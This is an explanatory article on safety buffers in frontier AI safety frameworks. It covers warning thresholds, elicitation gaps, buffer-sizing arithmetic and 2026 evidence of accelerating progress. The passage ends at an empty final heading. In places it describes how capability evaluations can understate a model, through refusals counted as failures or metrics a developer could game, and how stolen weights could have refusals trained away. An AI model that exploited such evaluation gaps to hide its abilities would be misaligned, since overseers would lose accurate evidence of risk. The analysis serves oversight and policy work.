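# Safety buffers between warning thresholds and dangerous capability levels in AI safety frameworks

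## What a safety buffer is and why frameworks have one

In AI safety policy, a safety buffer is the gap between the capability level at which a developer's tests give a warning and the higher level at which the model would pose a severe risk without stronger protections. Developers set out these levels in safety frameworks, their published policies on how they test their most capable models for severe risks and what they do when a model reaches a set level. They need a buffer because tests are occasional and slow while capability keeps rising, so a developer that waited for a test to show danger could easily find out too late. Similar ideas appeared earlier in engineering. US nuclear regulation, for example, used to have a special test for changes that reduced a plant's "margin of safety".

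### Safety frameworks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the approach in 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) aimed to keep protective measures ahead of whatever dangerous capabilities the models have. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework that September. By December 2025 eleven more companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve companies name capability levels that require new safeguards. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some laws now rest partly on them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts California's SB 53, New York's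 RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among these laws.

The core of a framework is a set of promises that if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company will put stricter safeguards in place. Anthropic (2026) calls these if-then commitments. In METR's biological weapons example, if a language model could walk a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols, its developer would have to make sure that users could not get that help and that nobody could steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone with enough computers can run. If the developer could not prevent the misuse, it would have to hold the model back, even from its own staff. If it could not prevent the theft, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and stop building models with such abilities until its security had improved.

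### The main terms

Suppose the latch on a garden gate is 120 centimetres up, and a small child who can reach it can get out onto the road. A reach of 120 centimetres is then the dangerous capability level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls this a Critical Capability Level, the point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. The company identifies these levels by tracing the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and working out the minimum set of abilities it would need. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes one example of a dangerous capability, a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.

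The parents draw a pencil line on the wall at 110 centimetres and agree to fit a lock when the child can touch it. That line is a warning threshold, and the ten centimetres above it are the safety buffer. Google DeepMind uses the term alert threshold. It sets these "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, and a model that crosses one may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. (The same framework has Tracked Capability Levels, which also lie below the critical ones. They are easy to confuse with warning thresholds, but they mark a smaller harm in its own right, significant rather than severe.)

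Evaluating an AI model is like asking the child to reach up the wall. Evaluations range from quick multiple-choice questions to uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices with a task. The result depends on effort, since a bored child will barely lift an arm, but one who sees a biscuit will stretch or fetch a stool. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. METR lists the usual methods: better prompts, tools such as the ability to run code, and further training, including training that stops the model from refusing harmful requests during the test.

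Developers improve models by using more computation in training and by finding better algorithms, and effective compute puts both on one scale. Anthropic (2023) defined it as roughly the computation that a model would have taken to train without the improvements in technique. If a developer doubles the training computation and uses algorithms that need only a third as much computation for the same result, effective compute rises sixfold.

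### Overshoot

Overshoot means training a model past the dangerous capability level before any test has given warning. Anthropic admitted in the first version of its policy that this is difficult to rule out, and gave practical reasons. Models come in discrete sizes, so a company that commits to a large training run may end up with a model well beyond its last one. Testing partway through the run helps, but it takes effort, and a half-trained model may look weaker than the finished one because it has not yet gone through the later stages that bring out its abilities. Serious tests are also slow, since they often need fine-tuning, which is further training on particular tasks.

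Slow testing has become a bigger problem as models have improved. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

Capability rises even when nobody trains a new model, because better prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods improve existing models. Anthropic therefore planned in 2023 to test on a calendar schedule as well as after each large jump in effective compute.

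An overshoot can do harm before the company releases the model, because a thief could copy the weights or the model could cause trouble while the company's own staff are using it. Anthropic therefore promised to have stronger security ready before training a model at its next danger level. If it overshot anyway, its written plan was for staff to lock down the weights at once and for a group including the chief executive and the head of security to decide whether to delete them. OpenAI has a level called Critical at which it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet that level for cyberattacks.

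### What the buffer has to cover

A buffer has to cover the growth in capability between two tests, the time the developer needs to respond, and the error in the tests. To see how these add up, suppose a developer expects danger at a certain amount of effective compute and places its warning threshold at one ninth of that amount, which makes the buffer ninefold. It runs its tests each time effective compute triples. Suppose also that effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in an illustration from Anthropic's 2026 policy in which computation triples and algorithms become three times as efficient.

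In the worst case for timing, a model comes in just under the warning threshold at one test and passes it the next day. The next test comes only when effective compute has tripled, six months later. By then, a threefold margin remains of the ninefold buffer, and growth at the same pace will use it up in another six months. If the developer needs four months to finish its tests, study the results and install better security, it will finish with two months to spare.

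That holds only if the test was accurate. Suppose the testers missed a way of equipping the model with tools that makes it perform like one trained with twice the effective compute. The margin is then one and a half times, not the threefold margin the test showed, and growth will use it up in a little over two months. The developer overshoots the dangerous capability level even though it tested on schedule and responded as fast as planned.

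The companies give separate reasons for each of these allowances in their own documents. Google DeepMind describes its alert thresholds as an allowance for models that might improve enough to reach a critical level before the next assessment. Anthropic made its first buffer larger than the interval between tests so that training could safely continue during testing. It also expected the buffer to cover elicitation errors. If a released model proved more capable than the tests had shown, the company thought it would seldom have to withdraw the model, because the buffer would still separate it from real danger.

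Elicitation tends to underestimate what a model can do, because testers can miss an ability the model has but are very unlikely to find one it lacks. For example, a model that has had safety training may refuse a dangerous task it could perform, and the refusal then counts as a failure. In a passage that METR reproduces, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. A safety buffer therefore has to allow for the model being more capable than its test results suggest.

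Even a developer prepared to stop training as soon as the warning comes has reason to allow for response time. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop in this way whenever its safeguards were not ready. A pause stops the growth that comes from training, but tools and prompts for the existing model keep improving. A pause is also expensive, so a company has reason to want room to avoid one. However, no buffer of a practical size can cover every response. METR thought that adequate protection against the most extreme capabilities might need advances in basic science that take a long and unpredictable time, and suggested that a company might commit to an indefinite pause in those cases.

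A very large buffer sets the warning threshold so low that models nowhere near dangerous cross it. A company then either pays for safeguards years early or gets used to explaining warnings away. METR listed constant false alarms among the ways the approach could fail. Anthropic planned to write new evaluations if analysis showed that an existing one had been too cautious, and to publish the change before it resumed training.

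### Compute, time and test scores

Developers can state a buffer in effective compute, time or test scores. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set one buffer as a multiple of effective compute for new training and another as a number of months for progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as METR quotes it, also used calendar months for fine-tuning and elicitation, because the company had no metric for how much those improvements add. A buffer in test scores is the gap between the score that triggers the warning and the score that would indicate danger, for example 30 per cent and 60 per cent on the same set of tasks.

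Converting effective compute into time requires knowing how fast effective compute is growing, and that rate changes. The invented developer's ninefold buffer lasts a year if effective compute grows ninefold a year. Anthropic calculates that if the rate of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, because two years of ninefold growth would fit into one. The same buffer would then last six months. In the worst case, the developer would have three months left after the warning instead of six, so its four-month response would come too late even though no number in the framework had changed. A buffer stated in months stays the same length, but the developer has to keep lowering the warning threshold as progress speeds up.

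Test scores are even harder to convert. A model's score on a set of tasks may barely change through one tripling of effective compute and then jump in the next, so a gap of 30 percentage points can be a long distance or a very short one. Scores also become less informative once models pass most of a test. When Anthropic's models passed most of its quick biology tests, the company could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". A model in that zone has used up the whole buffer that the quick tests can measure, and its real distance from danger is unknown.

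Choosing a unit involves a trade-off between how easy it is to measure and how closely it tracks the danger. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a company can measure training compute easily and forecast it early, but that it is a very imperfect proxy for risk, and that capabilities are a better one. Effective compute, unlike raw training compute, accounts for better algorithms, but it is still a weak indicator of whether a model has the particular skills a weapon-maker would need.

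Some frameworks don't quantify a buffer. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework still uses the phrase "safety buffer" without giving a number. Anthropic now describes its capability thresholds in words and declines to specify in advance which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed them.

### The buffer and the safeguards

Filters on a model's answers and better protection for its weights reduce the harm that a capable model can do, but they do not change its distance from the dangerous capability level. Google DeepMind therefore assesses each model twice. The inherent risk assessment, where the alert thresholds apply, covers what the model could do without protections, and the residual risk assessment covers the risk that remains once they are in place.

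Anthropic chose to measure the model without its protections because it reasoned that someone who stole the weights could almost certainly train away the refusals for less than one per cent of the original training cost. The company therefore defined its danger level by the model's underlying knowledge and abilities, and called for separate testing before release to check whether safety features would hold up in use.

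A safety buffer is much more useful to a company that has yet to build the safeguards for the next capability level. If those safeguards already work when a model reaches the warning threshold, the company has little left to prepare. In that case, Anthropic allowed training to continue once staff had turned the safeguards on.

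## How the size of a buffer is worked out

The first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks measured the buffer in effective compute. Both companies have since dropped these figures, but the original designs show how a buffer's size is calculated and how quickly a buffer is used up between tests.

### Two published designs

In September 2023, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so a model would trigger the warning when it still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

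In May 2024, Google DeepMind planned to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It intended to design warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of the dangerous capability level. Anthropic had no separate buffer for fine-tuning, so its sixfold buffer had to cover both kinds of progress.

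Google DeepMind treated six as a minimum, since its plan allowed for tests that gave warning even earlier, while Anthropic treated six as a target, and a test that gave warning much earlier could count as too cautious.

Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase in computation corresponds to a model only about 2 to 2.5 times as large. A rule of thumb gives a similar result: training computation is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training data. Developers tend to increase the two together, so six times the computation is enough to train a model about 2.4 times as large (the square root of six) on 2.4 times as much data.

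Neither framework shows how the company arrived at six. Anthropic expected that more dangerous levels might need a stricter design, such as tests at every doubling of effective compute or a larger buffer to allow for the pace of progress in elicitation.

### The remaining margin

Neither company published the calculation that follows, but it needs only their figures. Call the buffer *b* and the evaluation interval *r*, both as multiples of effective compute. If a model becomes dangerous at some amount of effective compute *D*, the warning threshold lies at *D*/*b*. In the worst case, a model comes in just under that threshold at one test. By the next test its effective compute has grown *r* times, to *rD*/*b*. Dividing *D* by this amount gives the distance that is left:

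remaining margin = *b* / *r*

For Anthropic's design the result is 6/4, or 1.5, so the model's effective compute could grow by another 50% after the warning before it reached the dangerous level. For Google DeepMind's design the result is 6/6, or 1, so the model could reach the dangerous level just as the test gave its first warning. Tests that gave a warning earlier than the plan required would have left some margin, but the plan didn't guarantee any. The three-month fine-tuning buffer has the same problem, because a three-month wait uses up all of it.

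When the interval between tests is larger than the buffer, dividing the buffer by the interval gives a result below 1, and a model can pass the dangerous level without warning. For example, a sixfold buffer with tests at every eightfold increase gives 0.75, so a model could be a third past the dangerous level by the time it is tested.

The worst case is unusual. If a model is equally likely to cross the warning threshold at any point in the interval, measured on a logarithmic scale, then half the time it will grow by a factor of less than the square root of *r* between the crossing and the next test. The median margin is 3 in Anthropic's design and about 2.4 in Google DeepMind's. Half the time, a developer that planned for the median would have less room than it expected.

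The remaining margin depends only on the ratio of the buffer to the testing interval. Anthropic could have doubled its margin to 3 by testing at every twofold increase, or by keeping the fourfold interval and enlarging the buffer to twelvefold. More frequent tests take more staff time and computing power. A larger buffer triggers the warning earlier, so the cost of the safeguards also comes earlier.

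Both companies also planned tests by the calendar, which can catch a model sooner. If effective compute grows smoothly at ninefold a year, it grows only about 1.7-fold in three months, so a thorough test every quarter would leave a margin of about 3.5 in either design. But a company's best model does not improve smoothly. If a four-month training run on a constant number of chips ends at 16 times the previous model's effective compute, the new model matches the old one after about a week, reaches four times its effective compute after a month and twelve times after three months. A company that tested only once a quarter could miss this twelvefold growth, which is twice the sixfold buffer, so it also needs to test at set intervals of effective compute.

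### Allowances for the response and for errors

Growth during the response and errors in the test have to fit into the remaining margin, and these allowances multiply together. Let *g* be the growth in effective compute while the developer finishes its tests and installs safeguards. Let *e* be the factor by which weak elicitation makes the model look less advanced than it is. Let *m* stand for other errors in the test, such as a warning threshold that lies closer to danger than the company thinks. (Anthropic later admitted that it could not measure a sixfold distance.) To avoid an overshoot, the buffer must be at least as large as the product:

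*b* ≥ *r* × *g* × *e* × *m*

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes it easier to see how much of the buffer each allowance uses:

log *b* ≥ log *r* + log *g* + log *e* + log *m*

The table below works through an invented case with the same four-month response, ninefold yearly growth and twofold elicitation error as the earlier example. This time the developer tests at every fourfold increase, and its warning threshold is 1.25 times higher than it should be.

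| Allowance | Multiple | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between tests | 4 | 0.60 |
| Growth during the response | 2.1 | 0.32 |
| Weak elicitation | 2 | 0.30 |
| Other test error | 1.25 | 0.10 |
| Buffer needed | 21 | 1.32 |

This developer needs a buffer of about 21-fold. A sixfold buffer has a logarithm of 0.78, and a fourfold interval uses up 0.60 of it, leaving 0.18, which is too little to cover even the elicitation error. Pausing training would shrink the allowance for growth during the response, but even with no such allowance the developer would need a tenfold buffer.

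Adding the logarithms assumes that all the errors are at their worst at once, which may be too pessimistic. When errors are independent and can go either way, engineers often combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Applied to the logarithms, this method gives an allowance of about 2.7 instead of 4 for two errors of a factor of two. It doesn't suit errors from weak elicitation, which nearly all go one way.

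Developers also risk counting the same capability gains twice, once in the definition of the danger level and again in the elicitation allowance. Anthropic's 2023 definition of its next danger level already covered any model that could reach that level with further work costing less than one per cent of its training cost. Google DeepMind likewise counted abilities that a model would gain from any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning or added tools. With definitions like these, the elicitation allowance only has to cover what the testers failed to find or foresee.

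The European Union has a similar rule, though without a number, in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the Code's safety and security chapter must set criteria for when a severe risk is acceptable and include a safety margin when it applies them. The margin must suit the risk and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The Code's examples include a model becoming more capable after the assessment, testers failing to bring out its full abilities, and people getting round the safeguards.

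The first two examples correspond to growth and elicitation in the formula above. The Code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which suggests a way to estimate *m*. A company could check how far its earlier assessments were from what its models turned out to be capable of. The formula has no term for failing safeguards, because a safety buffer leaves safeguards out. The Code's margin applies to a judgement about overall risk, so a developer with a large safety buffer could still fall short of the Code if its filters were easy to bypass.

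### From effective compute to months

A developer that wants to know how long a buffer will last needs a growth rate. If effective compute grows *G* times a year, a buffer of *b* lasts

12 × log *b* / log *G* months.

A sixfold buffer lasts about 9.8 months (12 × log 6 / log 9) at ninefold growth a year, the illustrative rate in a footnote to Anthropic's July 2026 policy. If progress is twice as fast, with ninefold growth every six months, or 81-fold a year, the buffer lasts half as long.

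| | At 9x a year | At 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| A sixfold buffer lasts | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Effective compute grows fourfold in | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| A remaining margin of 1.5 lasts | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |
| Growth in three months | 1.7x | 3x |
| Growth in six months | 3x | 9x |

If the developer tests at every fourfold increase, faster progress brings the tests closer together. The remaining margin stays at 1.5, but the developer has about one month to respond instead of two.

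A testing schedule fixed in months is less reliable because the amount of growth between tests can change. Suppose a developer has a sixfold buffer and tests every six months. If a model grows ninefold a year, it grows threefold between tests, leaving a margin of 2. If it grows 81-fold a year, it grows ninefold between tests and the margin falls to two-thirds, so the model can pass through the entire buffer without being tested.

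Anthropic's current policy relies partly on the calendar. The company promises a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it allows itself 30 days to publish such an analysis.

### How much progress sped up in 2026

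The doubling in Anthropic's footnote may already have happened. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

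If the old rate was ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer would last about seven and a half months at the low end of METR's range, five months at the central estimate and just over three at the high end. A developer that needed four months to respond would have enough time at the low end, but at the high end it would run out of time even if it caught the model right at the warning threshold. These conversions are rough because the doubling appears in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and a point on that index is not a fixed multiple of effective compute. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

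The same month, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, presents the record and proposes that developers use this measure in shared safety standards. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on the fourth is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of one gives a loss of zero, and a probability of one half gives 0.69. The model's loss is the average over a whole text, which OpenAI reports as log-perplexity.

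OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and 17 per cent a year in the second.

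The ratio depends on how one draws the lines. METR now gives a range of roughly four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news article reviewed by a human editor. The article adds that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break.

### Why loss is not effective compute

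It would be a mistake to put the sevenfold figure into the formula for months. Loss and effective compute are related, and Anthropic suggested in 2023 that a company could track effective compute through measures such as loss on a test set. To do this, a developer trains a series of models of different sizes by one fixed method and plots their loss against the computation used. It then finds a new model's loss on the curve and reads off how much computation the old method would have needed. The curve usually has the form

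loss = floor + *A* / *C*^*α*

where *C* is the computation, *A* and *α* are constants that the developer fits to its results, and the floor is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Each further reduction in loss therefore takes more computation than the last.

OpenAI released the losses without the curve. Raschka would still like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. The floor is also unknown. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), this is one of four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges in his own post.

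Suppose anyway that one curve fitted all 13 models and that effective compute had been growing ninefold a year before 2026. For loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute would have to grow at least seven times as fast. Effective compute would then grow by a factor of at least 9^7, or nearly five million, in a year. That rate is too high to be a believable measure of how fast a buffer is shrinking. A more plausible explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining was improving much more slowly than ninefold a year before the break, while its models got better for other reasons.

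The other main reason was reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to the OpenAI post, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A developer that had measured its buffer in loss would have thought it was making no progress for most of that time, while its models became far more capable.

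Loss can mislead in other ways. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this change. Developers can also manipulate the measure. Larsen and colleagues remark that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look further from danger than it was.

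Loss on a fixed dataset also depends on the training data. A model that has read more code will predict OpenAI's code better, whether or not it has improved at anything else. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ruled out this measure for comparing models trained on different collections of text. They trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computation, and better models as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Anthropic's illustration assumes a threefold yearly gain from algorithms.

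The break in OpenAI's record may also be a one-off. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If so, loss will not keep falling at the new rate. A long-term forecast of progress should allow for that possibility, but it does little to reassure a developer with a safety buffer. The buffer has to cover however much a model has grown since the last test, and a single burst can use up a sixfold buffer just as a lasting change of pace can.

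A developer that uses effective compute still has to choose the scale at which to measure it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that had tested the design only at the small scale would think its sixfold buffer was almost intact, but after its next large model only a factor of 1.5 would remain. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, which would limit such errors, and he has asked them to publish the data.

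## How warning tests are placed and how well the distance can be measured

The calculations for sizing a buffer assume that the distance between the warning threshold and danger is known. In practice, a developer has to estimate it from tests on models that are not yet dangerous. It is fairly easy to write a test that models will pass before they become dangerous, but much harder to work out how long before.

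### Building a warning test

A developer first chooses the dangerous task. With outside experts, it writes out how someone might do severe harm with a model's help and looks for the points where such attempts usually fail. A novice trying to make a biological weapon might fail for lack of practical laboratory skill, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide to current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The dangerous task for the model is then to guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure from start to finish.

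The most direct test is an uplift trial in which novices attempt a simulated version of the whole procedure, some with the model's help and some without. The Forum calls this a threat simulation. It makes a poor early warning because it takes a long time and a model that does well in it may already be dangerous.

The developer therefore looks for easier or partial versions, such as one stage of the procedure or written questions about why an experiment failed. It can also compare the new model with an older one it has already judged safe, which takes even fewer resources. For biology, the Forum lists two suitable public benchmarks: LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which covers knowledge that might interest an attacker.

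Testing partial versions of a dangerous task can give early warning because a long procedure offers many chances to fail. If a procedure has five stages and a mistake in any of them ruins the result, a model that gets each stage right 70% of the time will complete the whole procedure only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). At 90% per stage, it will succeed 59% of the time. Testers who measure single stages will therefore see progress well before the model can complete the procedure, but they should expect the success rate on the whole procedure to rise quickly toward the end. A model that can notice and repair its own mistakes will do better than this calculation suggests, so the warning will come closer to the dangerous capability than the developer planned.

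Next, the developer sets a pass mark. It has to be higher than a model could score by guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options, and lower than the score that would indicate danger. Human scores help to set both limits. If beginners with a search engine score 15% and specialists score 70%, the experts might decide that 60% indicates danger, and the developer might set the warning at 30%.

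Then it calibrates the test on earlier models. If a two-year-old model that has done no harm in wide use scores 40%, the pass mark is too low or the tasks are too easy. If even the newest model scores zero, the test cannot yet measure distance, because a model just short of solving its first task gets the same zero as one that is far from it. The Forum recommends giving every model the same style of prompt, correcting for test questions that have leaked into the training data, and checking whether a low score reflects inability or a refusal to answer.

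The last step is to estimate how much effective compute can grow between a pass and real danger. The developer plots its earlier models' scores against their effective compute, fits a curve and extends it to the danger score.

### One pass mark, three different buffers

The answer depends heavily on how steep the curve is. Suppose a developer has three sets of laboratory tasks. In each set, a score of 30% triggers the warning and 60% indicates danger. The scores follow an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top:

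score = 1 / (1 + exp(0.85 − *k* × log *C*))

Here *C* is effective compute divided by the amount at which a model reaches the pass mark, the logarithm is to base 10, and *k* sets the steepness. In the table, *k* is 1 for the slow-rising tasks, 1.6 for the medium ones and 3 for the fast-rising ones.

| Effective compute | Slow-rising tasks | Medium tasks | Fast-rising tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the pass mark | 30% | 30% | 30% |
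| 2 times as much | 37% | 41% | 51% |
| 4 times | 44% | 53% | 72% |
| 8 times | 51% | 64% | 87% |
| 16 times | 59% | 75% | 94% |
| Buffer (growth needed to reach 60%) | 18-fold | 6-fold | 2.6-fold |

The pass mark and the danger score are the same in every column, yet the largest buffer is about seven times the smallest. If the developer tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, as Anthropic planned to in 2023, its remaining margin on the medium tasks is 1.5. On the fast-rising tasks, a model could score just under 30% at one test and just over 70% at the next, so it would pass the dangerous capability level without any warning.

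The developer can estimate the steepness only from models it already has. An older model with a quarter of the effective compute would score 19% on the slow-rising tasks, 14% on the medium ones and 7% on the fast-rising ones. But on a test with 100 tasks, a model with a true score of 14% could easily score anywhere between 7% and 21% by chance, so the developer could not reliably tell which curve it was on.

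The uncertainty in models' test scores grows when a developer extends the curve through them to estimate the buffer. Suppose an older model scores 14% and a newer one 30%, each on 100 tasks. Chance variation in both scores gives the buffer a 95% range of about threefold to several hundredfold. With 1,000 tasks, the range narrows to about fourfold to tenfold, which a planner could use. But specialists have to write and check the tasks, so a thousand would be expensive. More tasks also would not help if the next model is built differently and no longer follows the curve.

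### Anthropic's review of October 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic published a new version of its policy and a review of how well it had followed the policy in its first year. In one unnamed risk domain, it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said its techniques could not produce confident predictions of a buffer, so it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead. That limitation applies to every domain.

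Anthropic admitted three other shortfalls. Some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline because its staff were still improving the elicitation. It also replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without revising the policy, although an ambiguous passage in the policy might have required a revision. Anthropic thought the new tasks better measured work that takes an expert two to eight hours, and it may well have been right. But a developer that changes its tasks also has to run its older models on the new ones, or it will have no trend to extrapolate.

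The late round shows that testing accurately and testing often both take time from the same staff. Anthropic extended the interval between tests to six months so that nobody would have to rush the elicitation. The buffer can then allow for less error in each test, but it must allow for more capability growth between tests.

Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. It defended the missing buffer measurements by arguing that capability was improving fairly smoothly with scale, although it accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later. That defence is reasonable for a company whose models are far from dangerous and whose scores are rising gradually, but it is weaker if scores start to rise faster.

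### How well trends predict

AI progress had probably already sped up when Anthropic published its review. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before. It dates the change to April 2024, six months before the review, and connects it with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. If a developer had fitted a straight line to the earlier scores and expected its buffer to last twelve months, the buffer would have lasted a little over six.

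Nobody could have been sure of the change at the time, because a few high scores in a row can be luck, and only results from later models can show whether they were. The timing and size of the acceleration are still uncertain. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete, but it was 40% rather than 90% and came in October 2024. Two careful estimates of the same progress therefore differ by six months on when it sped up and by about a factor of two on how much.

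Both measures are broad, which makes them easier to predict because surprises on individual tasks partly cancel out. Even so, Epoch AI calls a simple extension of its index a naive forecast. A warning test measures one narrow skill, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, and a model may gain that skill earlier or later than its general score suggests. The Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader abilities, so that developers can draw conclusions about dangerous domains without testing them exhaustively. It also warns that two models can perform equally well in general while one has improved in the narrow area that matters.

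Pretraining loss has the same limitation. Kaplan values it as a research tool partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a forecast of loss does not show which skills the model will have. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

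### The elicitation gap

A developer can also misjudge the distance because its testers did not bring out the model's full capabilities. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance they got and what a determined user could get. Some of Anthropic's tests in 2024 lacked two of the simplest elicitation techniques. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N sampling lets it try a task several times and keeps the best attempt.

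The number of attempts allowed per task can greatly change a model's score. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, it will score about 10% with one attempt per task and about 41% with five, as long as someone can recognise the right answer. If the pass mark of 30% assumes five attempts and the testers allow only one, they will report that the model is well short of the warning threshold when it has already passed it. On the curve for the medium tasks, the difference between 10% and 41% is equivalent to a 14-fold increase in effective compute, more than twice a sixfold buffer.

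The gap could also be far smaller. If the model always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the others, it scores 10% however many attempts it gets. Testers therefore cannot correct an old score with a formula and need to run the extra attempts.

A test can't measure the part of the gap that will be closed by methods nobody has invented yet. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much models gain from everything that happens after pretraining. He studied open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Among those whose pretrained versions predicted text equally well, scores on Epoch AI's index rose over time 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured prediction on code, web text or other data.

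Suppose the leading models take a year to cross a buffer measured in index points. By this estimate, developers could cross the same buffer with no improvement in pretraining in about 23 months, or in as little as 16 months at the high end of the range. A company that stopped pretraining larger models when the warning came would still use up its buffer at about half the usual speed.

The figure is a limited guide to a single finished model because Ivanov compared different models released at different times, and their developers may have spent heavily on reinforcement learning. A thief with stolen weights might not be able to afford that, while a user with a clever new tool might need very little money. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

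### Noise and saturation

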